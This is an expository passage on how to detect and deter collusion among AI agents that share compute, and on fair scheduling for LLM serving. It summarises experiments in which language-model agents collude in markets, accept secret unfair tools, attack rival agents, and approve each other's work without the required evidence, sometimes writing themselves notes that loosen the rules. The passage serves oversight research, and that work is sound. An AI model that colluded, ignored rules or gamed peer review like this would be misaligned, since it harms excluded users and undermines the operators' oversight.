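If K promotes M six times, M promotes K four times and nobody else does any favours, $r$ is 8/10.

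A high value proves little by itself, because two agents that often wait together will sometimes help each other by chance. The auditor should therefore subtract the number of favours to expect without any special tie:

$$x_{ij}=w_{ij}-\sum_t p_{ij}(t).$$

The sum runs over each occasion $t$ when $i$ did someone a favour, and $p_{ij}(t)$ is the chance that an agent in $i$'s position would have picked $j$. That chance is zero if $j$ was not waiting or was already next.

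Suppose K did 12 favours, and each time M was one of four agents it could have helped. If K chose at random, M would receive three on average. If M received nine, the excess is six, and nine or more would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 cases. But perhaps M's jobs use K's results, and agents with such a connection normally pick their partner half the time. Then the expected number is six, the excess is three, and nine or more favours would occur in 7 per cent of cases. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which the auditor has to estimate from other pairs, some of which may be colluding too.

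Reciprocity is of no use in the queue of A, B and C. B promoted A once and A never promoted B, so $r$ is zero. But A's only chance to return the favour came after its first stage, when B was already next. The order of the queue can therefore explain the one-sided help, and an auditor who inferred that A was compensating B in some other way would be guessing. A reciprocity of zero doesn't clear the pair either, since C still lost an hour. The measure also misses three agents that help each other in a ring, because $r$ is again zero.

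### The delay to outsiders

A better test asks what the favours cost everyone else. For a suspected coalition $S$, the auditor replays the same queue without the members' favours to each other and compares the finishing times:

$$D_S=\sum_{j\notin S}\max\left(0,\;F_j-F_j^{0}\right).$$

Here $F_j$ is when outsider $j$ actually finished and $F_j^{0}$ is when it finishes in the replay. The maximum prevents one outsider's gain from cancelling another's loss. In the example, C finished at hour 4 and would have finished at hour 3, so $D_S$ is one hour. $D_S$ does not depend on the number of favours or their direction. If K hands M a result or swaps places with an equally long job, the delay is zero, and the two can do this every day without attracting attention.

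The replay should remove all of a coalition's favours at once. Suppose C has a job that is worthless after hour 6. The job would have finished at hour 4, but two favours between A and B delay it by two hours each, so it finishes at hour 8. Removing either favour would let it finish at hour 6, just in time. A replay that removed one favour at a time would therefore attribute the whole loss to each and count it twice. The graph is still useful for suggesting which agents to treat as a coalition.

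The test's baseline assumes that the same jobs would have arrived at the same times. This is reasonable over an afternoon but not over a month, since agents adjust their requests to the queue they see. Replaying only until the queue next empties keeps the error small. The auditor must also leave out places that an agent reserved without a real job, because they would hide part of the delay.

Even an exact figure for the delay does not show why B promoted A. A's job may really have been urgent, and an operator might approve of promoting it. The auditor therefore has to check the reason B gave.

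### Innocent pairs among the suspects

Even a pool of 45 agents contains 990 pairs. If 10 out of 1,000 pairs collude, a test that detects 90 per cent of colluding pairs and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of innocent ones will flag 9 colluding pairs and about 50 innocent ones. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged pairs are guilty, although the test is right about most pairs.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 per cent for half of the flagged pairs to be guilty. Alternatively, the auditor can apply a second test to the flagged pairs. If both tests have the same error rates and their errors are independent, about eight guilty and two or three innocent pairs remain. Independence is a strong assumption when both tests use the same log. For example, two agents that share a project may exchange many favours and also delay outsiders, for the same legitimate reason.

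The problem grows with the pool, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of agents. With 450 agents there are about 100,000 pairs, and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would flag some 5,000 of them. Such a test is therefore better used to decide where to look than to impose penalties directly.

### Making collusion unprofitable

An operator need not catch every colluding pair if the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Let $g$ be the gain from a favour, $a$ the probability of an audit and $F$ the penalty if the audit finds the favour improper. Cheating brings an expected $g-aF$, so deterrence requires

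$$aF\;\ge\;g .$$

If a favour gains a pair 4 GPU-hours and the operator audits one favour in ten, the penalty must be at least 40 GPU-hours to deter it. This includes the 4 hours gained, so an operator that takes those back needs to add 36. If audits detect only 90 per cent of the improper favours they examine, the total rises to about 44 hours.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use a condition of this kind to model people who make false claims for benefits or credit. They assume that when several outcomes are stable, the claimants settle on the worst one for the auditor. Under this assumption, a pair that is indifferent between cheating and honesty at exactly 40 hours will cheat, so the operator has to go slightly above 40. The assumption does not cover everything a coalition can do, because each claimant still considers only its own payoff and cannot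 share gains or losses with others.

Penalties of this size exist. Das and colleagues mention that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times the turnover from the illicit deal. If the whole turnover counts as gain, auditing a tenth to a fifth of deals, depending on the fine, would be enough to deter them. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll plus up to $100. At the full $100, checking one driver in 21 would deter evasion of a $5 toll, while a larger toll would need more frequent checks.

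The audit rate needed for deterrence also rises with the size of the favour. With a penalty of 40 hours and audits of one favour in ten, a favour that gains 12 hours still brings an expected profit of 8 hours. Deterring it requires auditing 30 per cent of favours, whereas 2.5 per cent is enough for a favour worth one hour. The near-optimal policies of Das and colleagues likewise raise the audit rate with the size of the claim, so that claimants cannot evade the policy by switching to a more profitable lie.

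For promotions, the scheduler can calculate the delay every time, so $a$ is 1 and a charge equal to the gain is enough. The operator needs random audits to check what the log alone does not show, such as whether A's result was due at noon or whose job B was running. These audits deter only owners that have enough to lose. If an owner has only 20 hours of compute left to forfeit, a 40-hour penalty deters it no more than a 20-hour one, so the operator has to audit twice as often as it would if the owner could forfeit all 40.

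### Repeated allocation with few audits

Some operators cannot fine users and can only refuse them compute in future. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) ask how few audits are enough in that case. Their theory applies to any self-interested users, human or not. In each of $T$ rounds, $K$ agents report how much they value a single resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scheduler gives it to the agent with the highest report. The scheduler may then audit the winner, which reveals its true value, and it permanently excludes any winner found to have overstated that value.

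The penalty is thus the compute that an agent could still expect to win. Call its value $V$. An honest agent can expect at least $V$ from the rounds to come. A liar gains at most 1 in the current round and keeps its future with probability $1-a$, so lying does not pay if

$$1+(1-a)V\;\le\;V,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad aV\ge 1 .$$

This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of at most 1. An agent that expects to win 0.05 per round expects to win another 100 when 2,000 rounds remain, so an audit rate of 1 per cent is enough. With 200 rounds left the rate must be 10 per cent, and with 20 left the scheduler has to audit every win. The expected number of audits is the sum of these probabilities, which grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Auditing at a fixed rate is more wasteful because it checks agents already deterred by what they could lose, yet fails to deter those with little left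 to win.

The scheduler uses how often each agent has won so far to estimate what that agent can expect to win, and audits every win while it collects the data. Agents could try to distort the estimate, so the mechanism, which Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet call AdaAudit, lets any agent flag an estimate as wrong and force a new one. If the estimate for A is too high, the scheduler audits A too rarely, and A's rivals have a reason to object. If it is too low, the scheduler audits A too often, and A itself has a reason to object.

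They prove that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the total value lost, compared with always serving the most valuable job, is at most $K^2$, however many rounds there are. For ten agents, that is the value of 100 top-priority rounds. The expected number of audits is on the order of $K^3\log T/c$, where at least one agent's jobs are always worth at least $c$. They also show that the loss must grow with $K$ under any mechanism, and with $T$ as well if there are too few audits.

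The mechanism can still require many audits in practice. With ten equally successful agents and $c=0.5$, its formula sets the audit probability at 8,080 divided by the number of rounds left. If each round lasts an hour, the scheduler audits every win for the last eleven months. Over 100,000 rounds, or more than eleven years, it performs roughly 28,000 audits, not counting those needed for the estimates. The constants are chosen to make the proof work. An operator could try smaller ones but would lose the guarantee.

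Errors in the audits matter even more. If agents can shift an audit's result only by a limited amount, the guarantees still hold, because everyone exaggerates by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Random errors are worse, since they can permanently exclude an honest agent. The bound on the loss then includes a term proportional to the error rate times $T\log T$. At an error rate of 5 per cent, that term exceeds the total value that could be lost, so the bound guarantees nothing.

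The proofs show only that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, so they do not cover coalitions. Exclusion is a weak threat if B can then open a new account or have A submit its jobs. If A submits them, an audit would find each job exactly as valuable as A had claimed. Even before any exclusion, the audit would miss B's promotion of A, because it checks the value of the winning job and not how the job reached the front. The mechanism is also not designed to be fair. If one agent's jobs are always worth 2/3 and another's always 1/3, the ideal outcome in this model gives the first agent every round.

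An operator may instead be able to check claims before it allocates anything. In *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2025) consider an allocator with more identical objects than claims it can verify. The best rule serves the highest claims above certain cutoffs and distributes the remaining objects by lottery. An operator with ten free machines and time to check three claims of urgency would therefore reserve some machines for exceptional cases and allocate the rest by lottery.

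### Cost, privacy and useful help

Keeping the log adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* reports that checking each action before it runs, which also produces a signed record, takes a few milliseconds, a negligible overhead for jobs that take hours. Investigation takes much longer. In the example of 1,000 pairs, an auditor who spends an hour on each flagged pair works for nearly 60 hours to find nine guilty ones. Ranking the flagged pairs by the delay they caused would at least let the auditor investigate the most harmful first.

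The log also shows who works with whom and when their deadlines fall, which would help a coalition block them. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields the decision rule needs. The delay test needs identities, queue positions and job lengths, but not the content of the jobs. The stated reason is more sensitive, and the design in *aiAuthZ* lets the operator erase such text after a set period without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers only a fingerprint of the text. AdaAudit, by contrast, shows all the agents every report, winner and audit result so that they can flag a wrong estimate.

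Audits can also discourage help that harms nobody. Suppose the operator audits one favour in ten and wrongly imposes the 44-hour penalty on 5 per cent of the innocent favours it audits. Each innocent favour then carries an expected penalty of about 13 minutes. An agent that gets nothing in return would stop helping, and even two agents with the same owner would skip a favour that saves ten minutes.

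Exempting favours that delay no outsider removes most of this risk. For favours that do delay outsiders, the operator can make the charge proportional to the delay, so that moving a six-minute job ahead of a ten-hour one incurs a charge of six minutes instead of 44 hours. Colluding agents would then have more reason to hide their favours, for instance by running each other's jobs under their own names, and the operator could concentrate its random audits on these hidden favours.

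## Experiments with agents under rules, monitoring and penalties

A penalty deters an agent only if the agent works out what triggers it and changes its behaviour. Auditing theory assumes that agents do both. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions by putting language-model agents under written rules, monitoring and fines. The agents in these experiments run simulated firms, review each other's work or play games, but none of them queues for compute.

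### Incompatible tasks on shared machines

In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published eight experiments in which several copies of its Claude model worked in a shared environment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes one of them. Three identical agents, each on its own virtual machine, targeted the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), each agent had to convert the program into a different language, and the three attacked one another for control of the workspace. *When AI Agents Clash* adds that their instructions were incompatible. The agents called a truce, but their users still lost out.

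No schedule could have satisfied all three owners, because their tasks were incompatible. Conflict over a compute pool is usually milder, since a job that loses its turn can run later. The truce is more relevant to a pool, because agents can make a deal that ends their dispute without getting any owner's work done.

### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written prohibition with enforced rules in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language-model agent, decide each round how much of two products to make. Each product's price falls as its total quantity rises. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices and profits, and they keep notes. They can collude by splitting the market, with each firm making a different product.

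Some specialisation is normal if a firm makes one product more cheaply, so the severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, measures only the excess over ordinary competition. A run reaches the top tier if a firm specialises more than two and a half times as much as it would under competition.

The experiment had three conditions:

- **No rules.** The agents simply maximise profit.
- **A written ban.** The prompt prohibits collusion and market division and warns that someone may monitor the firm's decisions.
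- **Enforced rules.** A program checks the public figures for signs of collusion. It first warns a firm, then fines it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and can finally suspend it from the market. The agents see the possible sanctions and how to regain good standing, and the program records every step in a log that it can only add to.

Each condition had 90 runs, spread evenly over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tuned the fines in pilot runs and fixed them before collecting these results:

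| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean severity, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean severity, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, though it seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast and made things worse with GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement reduced severity in all six pairings, but the agents still broke rules they had read. The enforcement program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run, and acted in all but nine runs.

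It is hard to say which part of the enforcement worked. Firms under enforced rules also received a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify, while firms under the written ban were never told that they were in breach. A condition with notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the notices from that of the fines. The detector also uses specialisation and concentration, which define the severity scale, so a firm that learned to stay under the detector's thresholds would automatically look less collusive. Every enforced run included the protected log, so its own contribution is unknown.

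A scheduler could copy much of this design for favours that appear in its log, because it has a record of every promotion, just as the program in the market has a record of every quantity. But the harm in the market falls on imaginary customers, and no third agent loses its place. The experiment therefore cannot show how an excluded agent would respond, for instance by complaining or forming its own coalition.

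The best form of enforcement may depend on the model. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez) tested three forms on agents that set prices in a two-firm market: logging alone, a single request to revise the price, and a veto. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. Requests for revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below that level, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above it under all three forms. In its notes, GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's limit as a ceiling to stay just under. An operator that caps promotions should therefore choose a cap that would be acceptable even if every agent used it in full.

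Anto and Vazquez also compared the agents' private notes, their public justifications and a structured form in which the agents disclosed their strategy. The form was the clearest, but none of them reliably revealed how an agent understood the rule. The "stated reason" in a promotion log would probably have the same weakness.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found that agents coordinated less when monitoring was combined with restrictions on their messages, according to the summary in *Sticky Collusion*. In a compute pool, the same restrictions would also make it harder for agents to share useful results.

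### Agents offered an unfair advantage

A written rule might work better if it described the favour as unfair at the moment an agent makes its choice. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested this in two four-player games, one where players bluff about the cards they put down and one where they gather apples from a shared orchard that stops growing when nobody cleans the river. An agent could accept a secret tool, either a private channel to another player or hints that only the two of them could see. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The agent could decline without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

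Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the private channel and the hints, at least 98 per cent of the time, over 100 to 500 offers per tool and model. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the words about unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the private channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted them 100 and 49 per cent of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern.

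The instruction to maximise points explained some of the acceptance. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14 per cent of the time instead of always, but still accepted every private channel. The seven open-weight models that had accepted everything still did.

Most of GPT-4.1's attempts to form alliances failed because it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97 per cent of the hint offers it accepted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Requiring a partner's consent gave some protection, though an agent that could try again would probably ask someone else. When alliances formed among four smaller models, the members coordinated against the other players and opened lasting gaps in the scores. Some of this coordination was obedience to the hints, which in the card game told players not to challenge their partners.

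The rules of a compute queue are closer to the neutral wording, since they may permit promotions without calling them unfair. An operator could easily add a warning to promotions that delay others. This evidence suggests the warning would stop a few models but leave most unaffected.

### When following the rule costs points

Agents in a long-running pool also learn from what happens after they follow a rule. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, September 2026) tests how this affects agents that check each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and reuses its data. In each of ten episodes, two agents solve separate tasks and then approve or reject each other's results. The rule lets an agent approve a result only after reading its partner's complete work log. But the log runs to thousands of characters and the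 agents can exchange only about a thousand, so they can comply only by rejecting.

The rewards, however, favour approval over rejection when the partner's work is usually correct. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If the partner's work is correct with probability $p$, approving it unseen earns an average of $10p$ points and rejecting it unseen earns $10(1-p)$. With $p=0.87$, the rate for the model that Luo and colleagues studied, approval earns an average of 8.7 points and rejection 1.3.

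Across ten models, the two agents approved each other's work without the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of runs. When Luo and colleagues rescored ten of the fifty task sequences, the share of episodes with mutual approval ranged from 14 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but still reached 82 per cent, so greater ability did not prevent mutual approval.

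The habit builds up over several episodes. An agent rejects, learns that its verdict was wrong, and writes itself a note that loosens the rule. Of 100 agents running Qwen3.6, 98 wrote such a note before they first approved without a log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote a loosening note, its next verdict was an approval in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent after any other note.

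The written rule was enough when the reward was removed. In *Sticky Collusion*, 45 pairs from three other models played the same kind of game for ten episodes with no points at stake, and no episode ended in mutual approval. This fits the other results, since the ban in the simulated market failed where collusion raised profits, and prompt warnings often failed in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Telling agents to be fair seems to work when unfairness earns them nothing, but in a full queue it usually earns them something.

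This may not be collusion in the ordinary sense, because the agents broke a rule they could not follow without losing points, most of the work they approved was correct, and no third agent lost anything. The experiment shows how mutual approval becomes a habit, but not whether agents would continue if it harmed an outsider. An operator could create the same problem by requiring agents to check a job's deadline before promoting it but not letting them see the deadline. Agents that refused to promote jobs would delay urgent work, and those that promoted jobs without checking would usually be right.

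Fining only the bad outcomes is a fragile remedy. Suppose that approving without the log scores +1 if the work is correct and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it is not, while rejecting scores −1 and +1. Here $\lambda$ is the extra penalty for approving faulty work. Luo and colleagues show that approval still pays whenever

$$\lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The extra penalty must exceed 11 at $p=0.87$, 36 at $p=0.95$ and 196 at $p=0.99$. A penalty for the missing log itself need not grow this way, because it applies whether or not the work was good. For promotions, this favours charging for every delay to an outsider over fining only promotions that later prove unjustified.

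### Whether the habit outlasts its cause

An operator will often discover a coalition only after it has formed. *Sticky Collusion* asks what breaks it up at that point, using a shorter version of the same game with code-checking tasks only. Once a pair had approved each other's work twice without the logs, the experimenter saved its history and resumed it under different conditions. There were 15 such histories for each of three models, and 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the percentage of the next four or five episodes in which both agents approved:

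| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Fresh agent replaces one member, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Fresh agents replace both, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
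| Fresh agent replaces one member, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, although it should have been large enough. If the partner's work were correct 87 per cent of the time, as in the runs of Luo and colleagues, approving would lose 1.3 points on average and rejecting would gain 1.3, which satisfies the deterrence condition from the theory of audits. But the agents saw only a lower score and had to guess the reason. An audit message that named the violation reduced GPT-6-Luna's approvals in all 15 histories, but worked much less well on the other two models.

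A scheduler that fines an agent for a promotion should therefore identify the promotion and the agents it delayed. Even then, some agents may need more time to adapt. The fined firms in the simulated market had dozens of rounds to adapt and could lose their entire profit, while the agents here had only four episodes and faced a fixed fine. These differences may explain why penalties worked better in the market, though the models and tasks also differed.

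Replacing one member ended mutual approval when the reward stopped, because the newcomers never approved work without the log. The agents that stayed still approved in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of their verdicts for the three models. While the reward continued, the newcomers learned to approve too. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced member reached mutual approval within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini the figures were 13 and 4 of 15, and DeepSeek pairs always reached it.

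The experiment is relevant to the rule that no agent may help the same partner twice in a period. No pair colluded in the first episode after a replacement, so changing partners does delay collusion a little. But the newcomers had no memory of earlier collusion. In a working pool, the rule would often pair two agents that had each already exchanged favours with someone else, and they might collude immediately.

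Mixing models did not help much either. Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model, and in the simulated market, mixed pairs colluded about as much as matched ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about agents that set prices, but its results are compatible with these. According to *Sticky Collusion*, that paper found that collusion survives a difference in size between language models but breaks down when the rival uses Q-learning, a simpler method of learning from rewards. Having more sellers also tended to weaken collusion. A pool with many agents of quite different kinds may therefore be safer than these two-agent experiments suggest.

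Once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion immediately. When only the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts were deleted, collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. Few pool operators could wipe agents' memories, because the agents' owners control them.

Removing the original obstacle, by letting the agents send complete logs, worked best. The agents read the logs and approved only 2 of 135 pieces of work that the experimenter had made faulty. An operator could likewise let agents attach proof of a deadline to a request, so that urgent jobs no longer depend on favours. This would not stop a coalition whose only aim is more compute.

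The rates may overstate how persistently agents collude, because the study used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Two pilot tests in simulated markets were unusable because new agents did not compete by default, so the experimenter could not distinguish a lasting habit from ordinary behaviour.

### Training agents to require evidence

Luo and colleagues changed the agents instead of their surroundings, training Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each with a reward that depended on evidence. A verdict based on the complete log scored +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Without the log, rejecting scored 0 and approving scored −1, even if the work was fine. A program outside the agents' control counted the log as received if at least 99 per cent of it appeared word for word in the partner's messages.

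On ten new task sequences of ten episodes each, mutual approval without the log fell from 65 per cent of episodes to 1 per cent after training. The agents solved 86.5 per cent of their own tasks, compared with 87.0 per cent before training. They approved 92 per cent of the work whose complete log reached them, the same as before, so they had not simply learned to reject work. With a reworded rule and different message limits, mutual approval still occurred in at most 1.7 per cent of episodes over six-episode runs.

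The training reward also has to cover the agent's own tasks. Agents trained only on reviewing succeeded at 80.8 per cent of those tasks after four rounds of training, compared with 86.7 per cent for the full method. An owner would be reluctant to accept that loss to protect other people's place in a queue.

When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent still approved without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 69 per cent for the partner. Mutual approval requires both agents, so training one was enough to prevent most of it. In a compute queue, however, an agent can promote another without the receiver's cooperation, so training only the receiver would not stop the promotion.

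The method is also untested outside this game or with more than two agents, and it needs evidence that a program can check. A company that runs all the agents in its pool could train them this way, but the operator of a pool with many owners cannot. An owner that trained its own agents to refuse favours would leave the gains to owners that did not. The operator can instead apply the same rule in the scheduler, allowing a promotion that delays others only when the operator's own records confirm the deadline.

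## Measurements of built systems: what fairness costs

A scheduler rule applies to every agent in the pool, whatever model the agent runs on, but it may leave processors idle or delay honest users' jobs. Engineers have measured this idle time and delay mainly on servers that run language models for many clients at once. A client is an account that sends requests, whether a person or an agent uses it. Such a server is often the most important shared pool for agents built around a language model, because they call the model at every step.

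### The Virtual Token Counter

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced per-client fairness to language-model serving with a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter (VTC). VTC measures service in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The server processes a request's input tokens in parallel but generates output tokens one at a time, so an output token takes more server time. The server runs many requests together in a batch, and each stays there until its answer is complete.

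The scheduler keeps a counter for every client and follows three rules:

1. When the batch has room, it admits the oldest request of the waiting client with the lowest counter.
2. It immediately adds $w_p$ to that client's counter for each input token, and then $w_q$ for each output token as the server generates it. In the tests, $w_p$ was 1 and $w_q$ was 2.
3. When a client with nothing waiting sends a new request, the scheduler raises its counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting, unless it is higher anyway.

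A request with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens therefore counts as 2,000 units, and one with 100 input and 50 output tokens counts as 200. If one client sends only the larger requests and another only the smaller ones, the server handles ten small requests for every large one.

Like the virtual clock in weighted fair queueing, the third rule stops clients from saving up unused service. When Sheng and colleagues removed the rule, a client that had used little in the first five minutes received more than its share in the next five.

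Let $M$ be the number of tokens that fit in a batch and $L_{\text{input}}$ the longest input. If clients $f$ and $g$ both have requests waiting throughout a period, the service they receive differs by at most

$$|W_f-W_g|\;\le\;2\max(w_p L_{\text{input}},\;w_q M),$$

however long the period lasts. The scheduler cannot tell in advance how long an answer will be, so at worst it fills the whole batch with one client's requests before charging for their output. That client can then get ahead by the cost of a full batch. If $f$ is behind by that much when the period starts and ahead by that much when it ends, the difference is twice the cost of a batch. Sheng and colleagues prove that no scheduler can guarantee less than half of this if it never interrupts a request and never holds back one that fits.

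They tested VTC on ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to different models. They treated the 27 models as clients of one small server that received 210 requests a minute. The gap in the last column compares each client with the best-served one, leaving aside service that a client never asked for:

| Scheduler | Tokens processed per second | Average gap in service |
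|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 777 | 434 |
| VTC | 779 | 252 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute per client | 747 | 309 |
| Limit of 20 | 694 | 196 |
| Limit of 5 | 340 | 84 |

VTC reduced the gap by about two-fifths without lowering throughput. The strictest limit reduced it further, but only by turning away so much work that throughput fell by more than half.

The batch in this test held up to 10,000 tokens, so the bound was 40,000 units, or roughly half a minute of the whole server's work. The guarantee is weaker for occasional users. With $n$ clients, a new request from a client with nothing waiting or running may be delayed by up to $n-1$ times that much work, which is more than 13 minutes with 27 clients. In the test, however, only clients that exceeded their share had sharply longer delays. Extra accounts weaken this guarantee too, because they raise $n$.

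### Long waits for light users

A client can receive its equal share of service over several minutes and still wait a long time for a single answer. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Token Latency Fairness* with two clients, one that stayed within its fair share and one that flooded the server. Under their own scheduler, FairInference, the client within its share waited 3.2 seconds for the first token of an answer. It waited about 90 seconds under VTC (28 times as long) and about three and a half minutes under plain SGLang (66 times as long).

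The exact ratios are uncertain. Bali and colleagues give FairInference's delay tolerance as one second in one place and three in another, and they describe VTC as only about 25 per cent better than SGLang, which doesn't match the ratios. But even a much smaller ratio would matter to an agent that makes dozens of calls in a row.

FairInference guarantees that a client within its share waits at most $\delta$ seconds longer for each token in the pool than it would on its own fixed part of the hardware. The scheduler uses a performance model to estimate how long each token would take on that fixed part, sets a deadline for every token, and gives priority to the clients closest to their deadlines. It also reserves memory for a client's cached context if restoring that context could take too long.

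The operator chooses $\delta$. When $\delta$ is zero, the system behaves like a fixed partition that leaves unused capacity idle. A very large value gives the high utilisation of an ordinary server but puts no limit on delays. Bali and colleagues report that FairInference's throughput is at least comparable to that of other recent systems.

*Equinox* (2025) argues that VTC's token counts cannot serve as a universal measure of fairness, because users care about delay and operators care about hardware utilisation. It replaces VTC's single counter with one for each of these aims. Its scheduler must therefore predict both delay and utilisation before a request runs, which VTC avoids by charging for tokens as they appear. Another successor, DLPM, keeps token counts but also favours requests whose opening text is already in the cache. In Bali and colleagues' test, the steady client waited slightly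 longer for its first token under DLPM than under VTC.

### Fairness between agents

An agent fixing a software bug may call the model 40 times, with each call depending on the previous answer. If every request is delayed by 30 seconds, a person with one question waits an extra 30 seconds and the agent waits an extra 20 minutes. But treating all requests equally favours an agent that starts ten subagents, just as giving each agent an equal share favours an owner with many agents.

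Counting tokens doesn't fully solve this, because the compute needed for each token depends on how much context the model must process. Lee and colleagues ran batches of 32 requests and lengthened each one's context from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Generating the next token took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long for two models, but only 1.1 times as long for a third, which compresses its context. All requests in a batch advance together, so agents with long contexts slow down agents with short ones.

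Lee and colleagues therefore measure slowdown over a whole task, counting only the time its agents spend waiting for and running model calls. This plain slowdown rises when the pool is busy, even if the scheduler is fair, so they normalise it against ideal processor sharing. The normalised slowdown of the task that root agent $r$ started is

$$U_r=\frac{\sum_j\int_{I_j}\rho_j(t)\,dt}{\sum_j T_j^{\text{alone}}},\qquad \rho_j(t)=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{G(t)}{N(t)\,k_r(t)}\right\}.$$

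The sums run over the root agent and all its subagents:

- $I_j$ is the time during which agent $j$ has a request waiting or running. Time spent on outside tools does not count.
- $T_j^{\text{alone}}$ is the time its model calls would take on an otherwise empty server.
- $G$ is the number of machines, $N$ the number of tasks with active requests, and $k_r$ the number of busy agents within this task.
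- $\rho_j$ is the fraction of full speed to which agent $j$ is entitled.

Suppose one machine serves two tasks that always have work waiting. The first has a single agent, which is entitled to half the machine. If it takes 20 minutes to do 10 minutes' worth of work, its plain slowdown is 2 and its normalised slowdown is 1, so it got exactly its fair share. The second task has three busy agents, each entitled to a sixth of the machine. If each takes an hour to do 10 minutes' worth of work, the plain slowdown is 6, but the normalised slowdown is still 1. A normalised slowdown above 1 means that a task has fallen behind its share.

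The scheduler, Duru, calculates this figure continuously from the time each agent has waited and the work it has completed. It serves the agents that are furthest behind first, both when it assigns work to machines and when each machine chooses its next request. If a request does not fit in memory, Duru tries the next one to avoid wasting the space. If an agent's normalised slowdown reaches 1 while it is still waiting for admission, it can enter even when the memory budget is full. Duru then pauses agents waiting for outside tools until memory use falls.

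Lee and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions, including some from the coding assistants GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, on servers with too little memory to hold all the agents' contexts. They tested 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. Their baseline system limits how many agents enter at once, then serves their requests in order of arrival. They measured the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown, which only the worst-off 1 per cent of agents exceed.

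Duru lowered that figure by 44 per cent on average, while its throughput ranged from 92 to 127 per cent of the baseline's. Fairness improved in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the other, a Qwen model running Copilot sessions on Nvidia H100 processors, fairness worsened and throughput hardly changed. These sessions contained many long inputs, and the server generates other agents' answers more slowly while it processes one, which changing the order of the queue cannot prevent.

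A fairer scheduler may need less hardware. In a simulation of 48 hours of Copilot traffic, Duru finished 97.4 per cent of tasks within five times the time they would have taken alone, using 76 processors on average. Nvidia's Dynamo, with the same rule for adding processors, finished 93.4 per cent using 89 processors.

### Priority classes under an outside limit

Many agents call a model hosted by an outside provider, which limits how many requests and tokens the agents' operator may use per minute. The operator can't raise the limit and learns that it has been exceeded only when the provider rejects a call. With ordinary retries, the program making the call then holds one of the operator's worker slots until the call succeeds, so one busy client can block the others before their calls reach the provider.

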